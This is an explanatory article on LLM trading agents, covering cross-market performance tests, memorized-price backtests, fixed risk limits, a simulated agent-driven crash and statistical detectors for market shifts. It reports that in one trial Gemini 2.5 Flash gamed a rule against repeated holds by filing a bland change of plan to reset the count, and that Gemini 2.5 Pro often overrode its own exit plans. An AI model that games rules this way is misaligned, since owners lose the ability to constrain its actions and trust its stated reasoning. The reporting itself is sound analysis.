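| HKU Business School | Currencies, an index and metals, six weeks from April 2026 | At least 3 of 10 models made a profit | Qwen3.5 Plus, +9.9% | DeepSeek V3.2, −15.1% |
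| Tsinghua University | Chinese shares, January 2024–April 2026 | 5 of 10 models beat the index | Qwen 3.6 Plus, +85.3% | Kimi, −24.2% |

Performance in one market did not reliably predict performance in another. DeepSeek's model came second in the crypto season, and a later version came last in the currency test. Grok 4 came fifth of six in crypto, and its successor performed best in stocks. Because both the version and the market changed in these cases, the differences can't be attributed entirely to either. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran the same models for 50 days in both stocks and prediction markets (where people bet on events), and strong performance in one did not carry over to the other. High scores on a general ranking of chatbots didn't predict good trading either.

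Qwen models came first in three of the four tests, but the Tsinghua analysis suggests that this did not reflect lasting skill. The researchers removed the part of each return that came from general styles, such as a preference for companies of a certain size. The remaining return, from picking individual shares, was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine models, including the Qwen model that had gained 85.3%. An owner who raised that model's limits because of its gain would be rewarding a style preference, which makes money when the market favours that style and can lose money when the regime changes.

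### Different trades from the same data

Even in an unchanged market, the choice of model can matter more than the limits, so a limit set after watching one model may not suit its replacement. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on identical data for Apple, Google and Nvidia shares from the first quarter of 2024. When the models could commit all their money, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Grok 4 gained about 30% on average, with a maximum peak-to-trough fall of about 12%. Gemini 2.5 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less than 4%, with no fall greater than 2.5%. ThinkAdvisor reports that in one Alpha Arena stock contest, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt.

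The same model can also produce different sequences of trades when run repeatedly on the same prices. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) found this in *AlphaForgeBench*, even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The models bought immediately after selling, or the reverse, and prompt instructions to hold for a minimum time didn't fully prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these bad choices to the way the agents decide. Each call to the model judges a snapshot of the market afresh, with no built-in commitment to the previous trade. The model must also turn small, continuous price changes into one of a few actions, so a slight movement can flip "buy" to "sell". And it picks the most reasonable label for the current moment instead of planning a series of trades and accounting for their costs. They propose having the model write a trading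 program, which makes the same trades every time it runs on the same data. Such a program is easier to inspect, but its assumptions about the market stay the same when conditions change.

Changes to the input that a human trader would barely notice can have large effects on an agent's trading. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest and labelled them clearly, but several models read them in the opposite order and mistook falling prices for rising ones. Models also traded inconsistently when Nof1 used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. A broker's new data format can therefore cause a distributional shift even when market conditions are normal.

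Better information can also raise risk. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with $5,000 on about 100 US stocks for a simulated month, with and without a feed of genuine news. The news raised the agent's return from 7.8% to 11.6%, but also its annual volatility from 14% to 30% and the largest share of the account held in one stock from 39% to 80%. A $5,000 position cap would have allowed that holding of roughly $4,000. One month is too short to show whether the extra return would last.

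### Backtests on remembered prices

Owners normally look for these weaknesses in a backtest, but a language model may have memorized the prices used in the test. GPT-5 correctly described the trend in Apple's 2021 share price when Chen and colleagues asked about it without giving the model access to search.

Suppose a model remembers which way a share moved on 30% of past days and is right 52% of the time on the rest. Its backtest accuracy is 66%. Now suppose that in a different regime it is right only 48% of the time on days it doesn't remember, which would lose money. If it remembers 30% of the days in that regime too, its backtest accuracy is still 64%, which hides the loss. The problem may be worst for famous crashes, because so many people have written about them, and these are the periods an owner would choose to test how an agent handles a crisis.

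Li, Kim and colleagues could not rule out such memories in their own tests. They point out that any leak would have helped the language models, which still did badly, so the models' true weakness may be greater than they measured.

Testing an agent on favourable stocks and dates can also make it look better than it is. FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain on Tesla over about six months from October 2022, while the shares fell 20%. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o, which was still better than holding Tesla. But on randomly chosen stocks over two decades, it lost 0.1% a year. Testing only companies that survived has a similar effect, and 48 of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined reported a control for it.

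Researchers can reduce contamination by using only prices from after the model's training, as Chen and colleagues did, or by hiding the companies' identities, as the Tsinghua team did. In live trading, the model can't have memorized the prices. But recent or live data cover only a few weeks or months, so they are unlikely to include many market regimes.

### Adaptation or luck

Some agents have coped with difficult markets. Over the main StockBench period, which included a sharp fall in April 2025, all 13 models had a smaller peak-to-trough loss than the buy-and-hold portfolio, and eight had a higher return. But they did poorly from January to April, so the results seem to depend heavily on the start date.

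An agent's design can also help. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues built an agent that collects reports from several models, gives more weight to claims they agree on, and keeps a memory of how its past decisions turned out. In the first quarter of 2024, the agent without this memory earned more than the 19 people who traded the same shares in a simulation, at a similar level of risk. Adding the memory slightly lowered both return and risk. In a day-by-day test in the first quarter of 2026, the agent had higher returns and lower risk than single models and simple trading rules. The 2026 result is especially encouraging because the models were less likely to have learned those prices in training, but the two tests cover only one quarter each and the same three technology stocks.

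Short samples make it hard to tell adaptation from luck, or a shift from a bad run. If returns are independent from day to day, the measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $T$ is the length of the test in years. For a two-week contest (10 trading days) this is about 5, and for six weeks about 2.9. A good strategy might have a true ratio of 1. Showing that it had fallen to zero, with an estimate two standard errors away from 1, would take about four years, and the regime could change again in that time.

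The spread between models' returns is also weak evidence of skill. The best and worst of ten traders with no skill finish about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. HKU Business School found a gap of 25 percentage points after six weeks. Luck alone would produce that gap if each account had an annual volatility of about 24%, which is easy to reach with borrowed money. The school warns that its results reflect one set of market conditions.

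Having more contestants helps less than it seems to. If 32 independent traders each had an even chance of a profit, six or fewer would make one about once in 3,700 tries. But the Alpha Arena models traded the same group of stocks, so one bad fortnight for those stocks could have hurt most of them. In trial runs, Nof1 noticed that a model's stated confidence seemed unrelated to its results. Qwen was usually the most confident and finished first in the season that followed, while GPT-5 was usually the least confident and finished last, but with six models that could easily be a coincidence.

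*When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, from the finance newsletter magis, calls the public results so far "indistinguishable from random" and says none has shown a lasting edge. Firms with a profitable agent have reason to keep quiet, so public contests may understate what the best private systems can do. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but few results exist for them.

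### What a permission check compares

Permission checks don't take an agent's reason for an order as an input, and rules about behaviour can miss it too. In one trial, Nof1 allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured holding a fourth time. It filed a change of plan with a bland explanation, which reset the count, and then went back to holding, defeating the rule's purpose without breaking it.

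An agent can record its reasons for a trade. In Alpha Arena, each model had to state with every trade what would void that trade. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, bought the cryptocurrency XRP on the condition that Bitcoin stayed above $105,000. But the same model also judged whether its condition still held. In the trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its own exit plans more often than the other models did, and GPT-5 later showed uncertainty about what one of its own conditions meant.

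The permission checks do not test whether bonds still work as a hedge. Early in 2022, the agent that used bonds as a hedge orders $5,000 of a government bond fund. The order passes all four checks: the fund is on the permitted list, the order is within the cap, the account holds enough cash, and the price is close to that of the last trade. The same order would also have passed in 2019, when the hedge still worked.

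## How much protection do fixed limits still give?

The checks that let the bond order through are narrow, but this is also the best argument for fixed limits, because a wrong forecast can't make a check fail if the check doesn't use forecasts.

### The case for simple rules

With a $5,000 cap on ROAR and no borrowing, the loss on that holding can't exceed $5,000, however volatile the market becomes. But an agent that topped up the holding every time it fell could lose more in total, so the owner also needs a limit on the whole account. The cap also works from the first order, whereas it might take years to tell from returns alone that an agent had lost its skill.

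Fixed limits are also fast. A program can compare an order with a cap in far less than a thousandth of a second. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model roles debate each trade, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

A person can also find out why a limit blocked an order. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent with five limits, which cap the money in one trade, the total exposure, the money in contracts tied to one event, the loss on one position, and the account's fall from its peak. Each rejected order comes with a reason, which is hard to get from a learned policy.

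These advantages depend on keeping the limit outside the model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed hundreds of agents that traded crypto perpetual futures, mostly in simulated accounts at live prices. The developers told the model to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close the position. The agents did this in 45% of entries, but it did not change the position sizes they chose. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of the positions opened after this calculation, compared with 1.2% of the others, apparently because agents did the calculation mainly when trading aggressively.

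A limit in the order path works more reliably. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) covers agents that traded with real money on a blockchain. An order above the maximum trade size could not settle, whatever the model had written. In an internal test, better models raised the share of transactions built correctly from 87% to 96%, and checks outside the model raised it to 99.9%.

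### Hygentra's four agents

In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether four agents kept to their limits. They analysed 2,627 positions that the agents opened and closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026, mainly in crypto perpetual futures. All the authors work for Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents and paid for the study. They published the trade records, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

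For each position, a language model chose the asset, direction, stop-loss and profit target, within a strategy that Hygentra's staff had written. Separate software, the execution engine, placed the orders and carried out the stops. Each agent could hold at most five positions at a time.

| Agent and strategy | Positions | Loss within stops | Runs within position limit | Average return per position | Average in calm, rising markets |
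|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, momentum | 1,507 | 95.7% | 7 of 7 | −0.043% | −0.216% |
| Agent-2, reversal | 178 | 99.6% | 6 of 7 | +0.836% | −1.046% |
| Agent-3, breakout | 349 | 98.1% | 3 of 3 | +0.028% | −0.144% |
| Agent-4, trend-following | 593 | 99.1% | 7 of 7 | +0.062% | −0.190% |

The returns include an assumed fee of 0.09% per position. A market counted as calm and rising if Bitcoin had gained over the previous week and its recent volatility was in the lowest third of its history up to then.

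Across all four agents, 97.5% of gross loss stayed within the stops declared when the positions opened. If a position with a 1% stop loses 1.5%, one percentage point counts as inside the stop and half a point as outside. This measure is lenient about rare large overshoots, because 98 losses at the stop and two at 2.3 times the stop would also score 97.5%. The distribution of losses is still reassuring, since the median losing position closed at its stop and only 1.5% of losing positions lost more than one and a half times the declared amount.

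The evidence is much weaker for real trading than for simulated trading. Bitcoin fell 29% between 10 May and 30 June, but Hygentra only began placing real orders on 21 July. Every position during the fall was therefore simulated, and simulated stops don't depend on finding real buyers. The 483 real trades, 18% of the total, took place over 38 days during the recovery, and the stops weren't working for 13 of those days.

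The study also can't show how much money the stops saved, because it has no comparison group of agents without them. Position size is missing from about 89% of the records, so a 1% loss on a position could have been a trivial or a serious loss for the account.

### The position limit and the August outage

Hygentra applied the five-position limit separately to each run (one deployment of one agent). Agents respected it in 23 of 24 runs. In the remaining run, Agent-2 reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days, from 19 February to 18 March. A check that counted open positions before each order would have refused the sixth, so it evidently wasn't a hard limit in that run. Naja and colleagues list the limit among the rules in the agents' prompts.

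From 9 May, each agent also traded in two runs at once, so it could hold ten positions without breaking the limit of five in either run. For 31% of the positions in the second run, the agent already held the same asset in the same direction in the first.

From 13 to 25 August, while Hygentra was moving its systems, a configuration flag turned off the engine's stop-losses and profit targets. The agents had not chosen this. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two days during the outage, which would have hurt any short position without a stop. Other processes, such as jobs that match internal records with the exchange's, eventually closed 30 positions.

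The outage happened to improve the results. Without those 30 positions, Agent-3's returns add up to a loss of 4.7 percentage points instead of a gain of 9.9. When the engine came back on, it also recorded overdue stops at their declared levels, so some losses may look smaller than they were. Although fixed limits don't need a detector of market shifts, they stop working when someone switches off the software that enforces them.

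### Missing limits in published designs

Hygentra's agents at least had stops outside the model, which many published designs lack. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, two researchers at Texas A&M University present FARSIGHT, a checklist for rating trading agents, and apply it to 15 academic designs.

None of the 15 designs got full marks for containing losses, which requires a numerical limit that takes effect without approval from the model or a person. Six got partial marks, for features such as trading more cautiously after losses, and nine got none. No design got full marks for reacting to a shock, which requires a way to stop trading without waiting for the model, and 12 got no marks. The researchers rated what each paper describes, so a running system might have controls that its paper leaves out.

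They also audited the code of the seven designs that had an official release. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, examined each release in three separate runs, and a script searched for trading functions and risk limits. No release had code outside the model that enforced a stop-loss, a position cap or a limit on total losses. TradingAgents has a field for a stop-loss, but the model fills it in and no code acts on it. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. FinMem's cautious mode is in the code but inactive. The ratings count such inactive features as partial evidence, so even the low ratings are somewhat generous.

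None of the seven releases can place an order. They are research prototypes that produce decisions or run backtests, so a missing limit does no harm until someone connects a prototype to a broker. A developer who does that has to add every limit, and might wrongly assume from the paper that some already exist.

Systems that can already trade do somewhat better. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined agents and broker connections for options trading. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 had a documented limit outside the model that applied before each trade. Only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss before entering a trade.

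The difference between a size limit and a loss limit is especially large for options. Suppose an agent sells a put with a strike price of $100 and buys another at $95 as protection, collecting a net premium of $1 a share. It can lose at most $400 on a contract of 100 shares. Without the protective put, it can lose up to $9,900. A limit of one sold contract allows either position, but a $500 limit on the maximum loss rules out the unprotected one.

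### A simulated crash with 400 agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* estimates the harm from missing limits by combining tests of real language models with a simulated market. The researchers first showed each of three models 108 market situations three times. The situations covered three stocks and nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The model either had just bought its 300 shares or was already down 3% on them, and half the situations included bad news about the company.

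Without news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold after a 6% fall in 89% of cases if its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

Hundreds of simulated agents then made choices at these measured frequencies in a market for a single stock worth $100. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Agents that sold did so in one order for all their shares, as the models had. Ten minutes into the simulation, an outside seller began the 220,000-share sale described earlier, which lowers the price by 9.2% when no agents are in the market.

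With 400 agents following DeepSeek's choices, the price fell by an average of 17.3%. The outside seller's orders put the agents' positions at a loss, which is when DeepSeek tended to sell. Each agent's sale lowered the price further and made the next agent more likely to sell. The sales also had a growing effect on the price, because the simulation reduces liquidity as volatility rises. In one run, the agents pushed the price from about $91 to $82. On average, they sold 66% of their shares at least 5% below the stock's value, and their owners finished 6.9% behind investors who had held.

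The researchers then added two controls outside the model. A loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position ($900 on $30,000) and capped its holding at 300 shares. A halt froze new orders for ten minutes if the price fell by more than three times its usual one-minute standard deviation within a minute. Both used the broker's prices and worked without calling the model.

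The table gives the average deepest fall for this sale and for the smaller one of 120,000 shares.

| Agents and controls | Smaller sale, DeepSeek | Smaller sale, Gemini | Larger sale, DeepSeek | Larger sale, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| 400 agents, loss limit | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, halt | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

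Luna's agents made no difference to either fall, because Luna didn't trade on price changes alone.

The loss limit worked because it stopped agents before most of them sold. The researchers set the limit at 3%, the same loss at which they had measured the models' selling. A 10% limit would probably have come too late. In a separate test with a false news report, 6% of runs still had a crash of at least 5% with the loss limit alone, because agents sold before they had lost anything.

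The halt responds to the market, so it isn't strictly a fixed limit. It is a very simple detector with a fixed threshold, and it raises false alarms. It stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. With the loss limit also in place, price falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of those without agents.

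### How far the simulation can be trusted

The main result held across 15 versions of the simulation, which varied the agents' speed, the number of bargain hunters and the effect of each sale on the price, among other things. Without controls, 400 DeepSeek-style agents deepened the larger fall by at least 3.5 percentage points in every version. With both controls, every fall stayed within 1.1 points of its level without agents.

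Agents that made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes did more damage because they sold earlier in the crash, and the price fell 35.9%. Mixing the three models reduced the fall to 12.8%. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks left it at 12.9%, so it was no substitute for controls on the agents themselves.

None of the 15 versions changed the 3% loss threshold, however. The estimates of the models' behaviour are also rough, since each selling frequency came from only nine answers. Randomly resampling those answers moved the 17.3% figure between 15.8% and 18.1%. The researchers tested live model decisions at the simulated prices only with Luna and only after bad news. They also chose a market about as deep as a thinly traded stock's, and a deeper market would take more agents to disrupt.

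### Stopping an agent or selling its position

The simulated loss limit stops an agent from trading and leaves it holding its shares. With a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% loss instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own thresholds. The halt couldn't prevent this in the larger crash, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

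Hygentra's stops also close losing positions, and they seemed to work well, but a stop-loss that protects one owner can harm everyone if enough owners use it. The main difference between Hygentra and the simulated market is scale. Hygentra ran four agents, mostly in simulation and mostly in heavily traded cryptocurrencies, so their sales had little or no effect on prices. The simulated market had 400 agents, which all had the same threshold and held 120,000 shares of one thinly traded stock.

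### Obeying the rules and still losing

Agent-1 kept 95.7% of its gross loss within its stops and never exceeded its position limit, but it lost an average of 0.043% per position. When Naja and colleagues recalculated its results as if every loss had stopped exactly at the declared level, it still lost an average of 0.023%. It won 42.5% of the time and needed about 44.6% to break even, a gap small enough that it could be bad luck. Agent-1 gained an average of 0.047% before the assumed fee, so it may have had a slight advantage that it lost to fees by trading too often, which a stop-loss can't prevent.

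Calm, rising markets are a clearer example. All four agents lost money in them, across a total of 703 positions. The average loss of 0.24% per position adds up to about 169 percentage points, more than the agents' combined gain of 131 over the whole study. According to Naja and colleagues, these strategies need large price moves to reach their profit targets, and in a slow rise the price reached the stop-loss first. An agent that recognised this might have paused or chosen closer targets, but these agents kept trading, and their limits did not require them to stop.

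Three of the four agents used the same median stop in calm and volatile markets, which Naja and colleagues count as a sign of discipline. Barton and colleagues found similar constancy among their agents but call it the largest defect in their record. They sorted 6,400 positions into six bands by volatility and found a median leverage of 5 in every band, although the most volatile band was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest. Forced closures rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest band to 4.3% in the most volatile, and even excluding those closures, the median loss was about six times as large. Both judgements are reasonable, because a constant setting shows that an agent hasn't loosened its rules under pressure, but not that the rules suit the market.

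In the simulated crash, the controls worked by making agents do nothing. That was the right choice because the stock was still worth $100 and its price recovered within the hour. In another test, the stock's value really fell by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners again did worse than investors who held. But the value fell only once. If a company's shares kept falling for weeks, an agent stopped at a 3% loss would still hold its whole position. Neither study tested whether an agent could recognise when to hold and when to sell.

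## How can a shift be detected, and how quickly?

Hygentra's limits did not respond when the market stopped suiting its agents. To respond, a limit needs a detector, a program that compares recent data with a reference and raises an alarm when the two differ enough. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how variables move together, evaluates a detector by two averages: the number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

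### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

A detector can collect recent inputs, such as the last 100 returns, and measure how far their distribution is from that of the training data. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of recent returns in range $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of training returns in the same range. Suppose ROAR moved by less than 2% on 90% of training days but on only 60% of recent days. The divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or 0.31. It would be zero if the shares matched. It would be infinite if a recent return fell in a range that was empty in training, so developers usually add a small count to every range.

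Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no ranges and can handle many inputs at once. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is close to 1 for similar observations and close to 0 for very different ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are training observations, and $y$ and $y'$ are recent ones. If both groups come from the same distribution, observations are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is zero.

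Kernel detectors can catch a change in volatility that leaves the average return unchanged. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) compared them with other detectors on simulated data, including a series whose volatility began to behave differently. One kernel detector was typically the fastest when it caught the change, and detectors that track only the average did poorly.

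Both measures are noisy on short samples. With 20 equally likely ranges and 100 returns, the KL divergence averages about 0.095 even if nothing has changed. A 25% rise in volatility adds at most 0.058, so it is hard to detect. A longer sample reduces the noise but mixes more old data with the new. Both measures also miss changes in how outcomes depend on the inputs, because they don't use outcome data.

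### CUSUM and a doubling of volatility

A cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds each return's log-likelihood ratio to a running total. The ratio is positive if the return fits a changed market better than an unchanged one.

Suppose returns are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, and the change to detect is a doubling of volatility from $\sigma$ to $2\sigma$. The score for a return $x$ is

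$$z = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = -\ln 2 + \frac{3}{8}\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the bell curves before and after the change. The second curve is twice as wide and half as tall, which produces the $-\ln 2$. A return of one standard deviation scores −0.32 and a return of three scores +2.68. The score turns positive at about 1.36 standard deviations.

The detector adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

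$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. Before the change, $(x/\sigma)^2$ averages 1, so the score averages −0.32 and the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, $(x/\sigma)^2$ averages 4, so the score averages 0.81 and the total climbs.

A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ returns before a false alarm, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). For an average of at most one false alarm per 10,000 returns, the threshold is $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.21$. A total that grows by 0.81 per return reaches that threshold after about 11 returns.

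Suppose ROAR's usual daily volatility is 1%, and on six days it moves −2.5%, +1%, −3%, +2%, −3.2% and −2.4%. The total after each day is 1.65, 1.33, 4.01, 4.82, 7.97 and 9.43, so the alarm comes on the sixth day. It comes early because these moves are large even for a market with doubled volatility.

The figure of 11 is a first-order estimate because it ignores how far the last return carries the total past the threshold. Gary Lorden's 1970 inequality accounts for this overshoot and puts the average delay at no more than about 19 returns.

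On minute data, the detection delay of 11 returns is 11 minutes, and the detector raises a false alarm about once every 26 trading days. On daily data, the same delay is over two weeks, and a false alarm occurs about once in 40 years. Over those 11 days, the 99% value at risk of a $5,000 holding, calculated with the earlier formula, is about $770, twice what it would be if volatility had stayed at 1%. An owner who accepted one false alarm a year on daily data could cut the delay to about 7 days.

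### Why faint changes take so long

If volatility is multiplied by $r$, a CUSUM designed for that change gains an average of

$$I(r) = \frac{r^2-1}{2} - \ln r$$

per return. For a 25% rise this is only 0.058, and the delay is about 160 returns, which is 2 hours and 40 minutes on minute data and seven and a half months on daily data.

| Rise in volatility | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 returns | Per 10,000 | Per 100,000 |
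|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 119 | 158 | 198 |
| 50% | 31 | 42 | 52 |
| 100% | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| 200% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A better algorithm would not help much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains a bound from 1971 that covers every detector with an average of at least $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm. For large $\gamma$, the worst-case average delay is at least about

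$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

The denominator, $D$, is the KL divergence of the distribution after the change from the distribution before it. For a change in volatility, $D$ equals $I(r)$. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to errors by language models, describes $D$ as the average evidence each observation supplies. A false-alarm constraint of $\gamma$ requires $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence before raising an alarm. CUSUM reaches the bound, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

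The delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$, so making false alarms rarer lengthens it only a little. An owner who ran 20 detectors could keep the combined false-alarm rate at one per 10,000 returns by setting each detector to one per 200,000, which would lengthen the delay for a doubling from 11 returns to 15. But for small changes $I(r)$ is roughly the square of the rise, so halving the rise makes the delay about four times as long. Only more frequent data, additional inputs or more false alarms can shorten it.

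The optimality result assumes that the designer knows the distributions before and after the shift. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of volatility scores an average of −0.11 per return after a 25% rise, so its total still tends towards zero and it will usually miss the rise. Lorden also analysed a version that tries many possible changes and uses whichever best fits the data. When false alarms are required to be rare, the delay of this version comes close to the bound.

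Real returns also don't follow the assumed bell curve. A single return of 5.14 standard deviations is enough to trigger the alarm. If returns were normal, fewer than one in 3 million would be that large. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of returns with extreme moves, about one in 520 is, so the owner gets roughly 20 times as many false alarms as planned. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) studies detectors built for such data. As the size of the change grows, their detection delay at first falls in inverse proportion to the square of that size, then in inverse proportion to the size itself, and finally levels off.

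### Regime models

Bayesian online change-point detection keeps a probability for every possible run length $r_t$, meaning the number of returns since the last change. With each new return $x_t$ it updates them:

$$P(r_t \mid x_{1:t}) \propto \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid r_{t-1}, x_{1:t-1})\; P(r_{t-1} \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

The estimated probability of a recent change depends on the assumed chance of a change and on how well the data since the last change predicted the new return. After a long calm spell, several large returns make a recent change more likely. The developer doesn't need to specify the new volatility in advance, but one extreme return can look like a change.

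A hidden Markov model assumes a fixed number of regimes, each with its own distribution of returns and a chance of switching to another. It calculates the probability of being in regime $k$ now:

$$\pi_t(k) \propto p(x_t \mid k) \sum_j A_{jk}\,\pi_{t-1}(j)$$

where $A_{jk}$ is the chance of moving from regime $j$ to regime $k$. Suppose a turbulent regime has twice the volatility of a calm one, each regime has a 1% chance of ending on any day, and the probability of turbulence is 1%. A return of three calm standard deviations raises it to 23%, and a second one raises it to 82%. The model can recognise a familiar regime quickly, but it has no regime for a market unlike any in its training data. It assigns such a market to whichever known regime fits least badly, possibly with near certainty.

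Volatility models of single assets also miss a change in correlation. Suppose the correlation between daily share and bond returns goes from −0.3 to +0.5, with both volatilities unchanged. Separate CUSUMs for the two volatilities gain no evidence of the change. A joint CUSUM for the correlation gains 0.36 per day and detects the change in about 26 days, with one false alarm per 10,000 days. For an agent that uses bonds as a hedge, the joint CUSUM is probably a better warning than the agent's own losses.

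### The model's own uncertainty

A developer can train several copies of a policy from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. For $M$ copies with outputs $f_m(x)$ and average output $\bar f(x)$, the disagreement is

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

High disagreement between copies of an agent suggests an input outside the training data, such as a 12% fall in ROAR. But copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Five agents trained on prices from before 2022 might all have bought bonds to offset losses on shares.

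Reconstruction error instead detects shifts in the inputs. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each training observation $x$ and rebuild it as $\hat x$, and the detector tracks the error $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$. The error tends to be high for an unfamiliar combination, such as heavy trading with few orders waiting, even if each part is normal. It does not rise when a familiar input starts leading to a different outcome, because it depends only on the input.

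*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a common practice of reducing each input to one number, such as the model's confidence, and raising an alarm when recent numbers no longer resemble earlier ones. This method fails if the model becomes more confident on inputs outside its training data, as in the earlier example of a 12% fall.

### Forecast errors and test martingales

Forecast errors can reveal a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A model might issue a range that should contain the next return 90% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the width of such a range from the sizes of past errors, without assuming a bell curve. A detector can then count the misses:

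$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_t \notin C_t\}$$

where $C_t$ is the range and $y_t$ the outcome. If volatility doubles and the ranges don't adjust, the miss rate goes from 10% to 41%. A CUSUM on misses needs about 28 returns to detect this, against 11 for one that uses the returns themselves, because a count treats a narrow miss and an enormous one alike.

A conformal test martingale uses more of the information by ranking each error among earlier ones. If $s_t$ is the size of the latest error, its p-value is

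$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t : s_i > s_t\} + \xi_t\,\#\{i \le t : s_i = s_t\}}{t}$$

where $\xi_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The p-value is therefore small when the latest error is among the largest so far. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the next step as a gambler betting against that assumption. The gambler starts with $S_0 = 1$ and multiplies the stake each time by a payoff $f(p_t)$ that averages 1 if nothing has changed:

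$$S_t = S_{t-1}\, f(p_t), \qquad \text{for example } f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt p}$$

The alarm is raised when $S_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most $\alpha$. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, the owner sets the threshold at 100. With the payoff above, an error in the top 1% multiplies the stake by 5, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm. The guarantee holds even if the owner checks after every forecast, a property that *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI models, calls anytime-valid.

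*Deceptive Risk Minimization* uses one score to detect changes in inputs and another, which takes outcomes into account, to detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If only the martingale based on the second score rises, the market may look the same while the strategy has stopped working.

The guarantee can slow detection, because this stake typically shrinks by about 18% per forecast in an unchanged market. After 100 calm forecasts, the gambler would need about 15 errors in the top 1% to reach 100, instead of three. A developer can stop the stake from falling below 1, much as CUSUM stops at zero, but the lifetime guarantee then no longer holds. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves limits on the delay for a detector of this family. It also notes that crossing the threshold soon after a change is not a correct alarm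 if a false alarm came first.

Returns also violate the method's main assumption, that the order of the scores carries no information. Large moves tend to follow large moves even within an ordinary regime, so a martingale on raw returns may raise an alarm when this normal clustering occurs. Dividing each error by a volatility forecast reduces the problem but makes the detector depend on that forecast.

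### Delays in simulated markets

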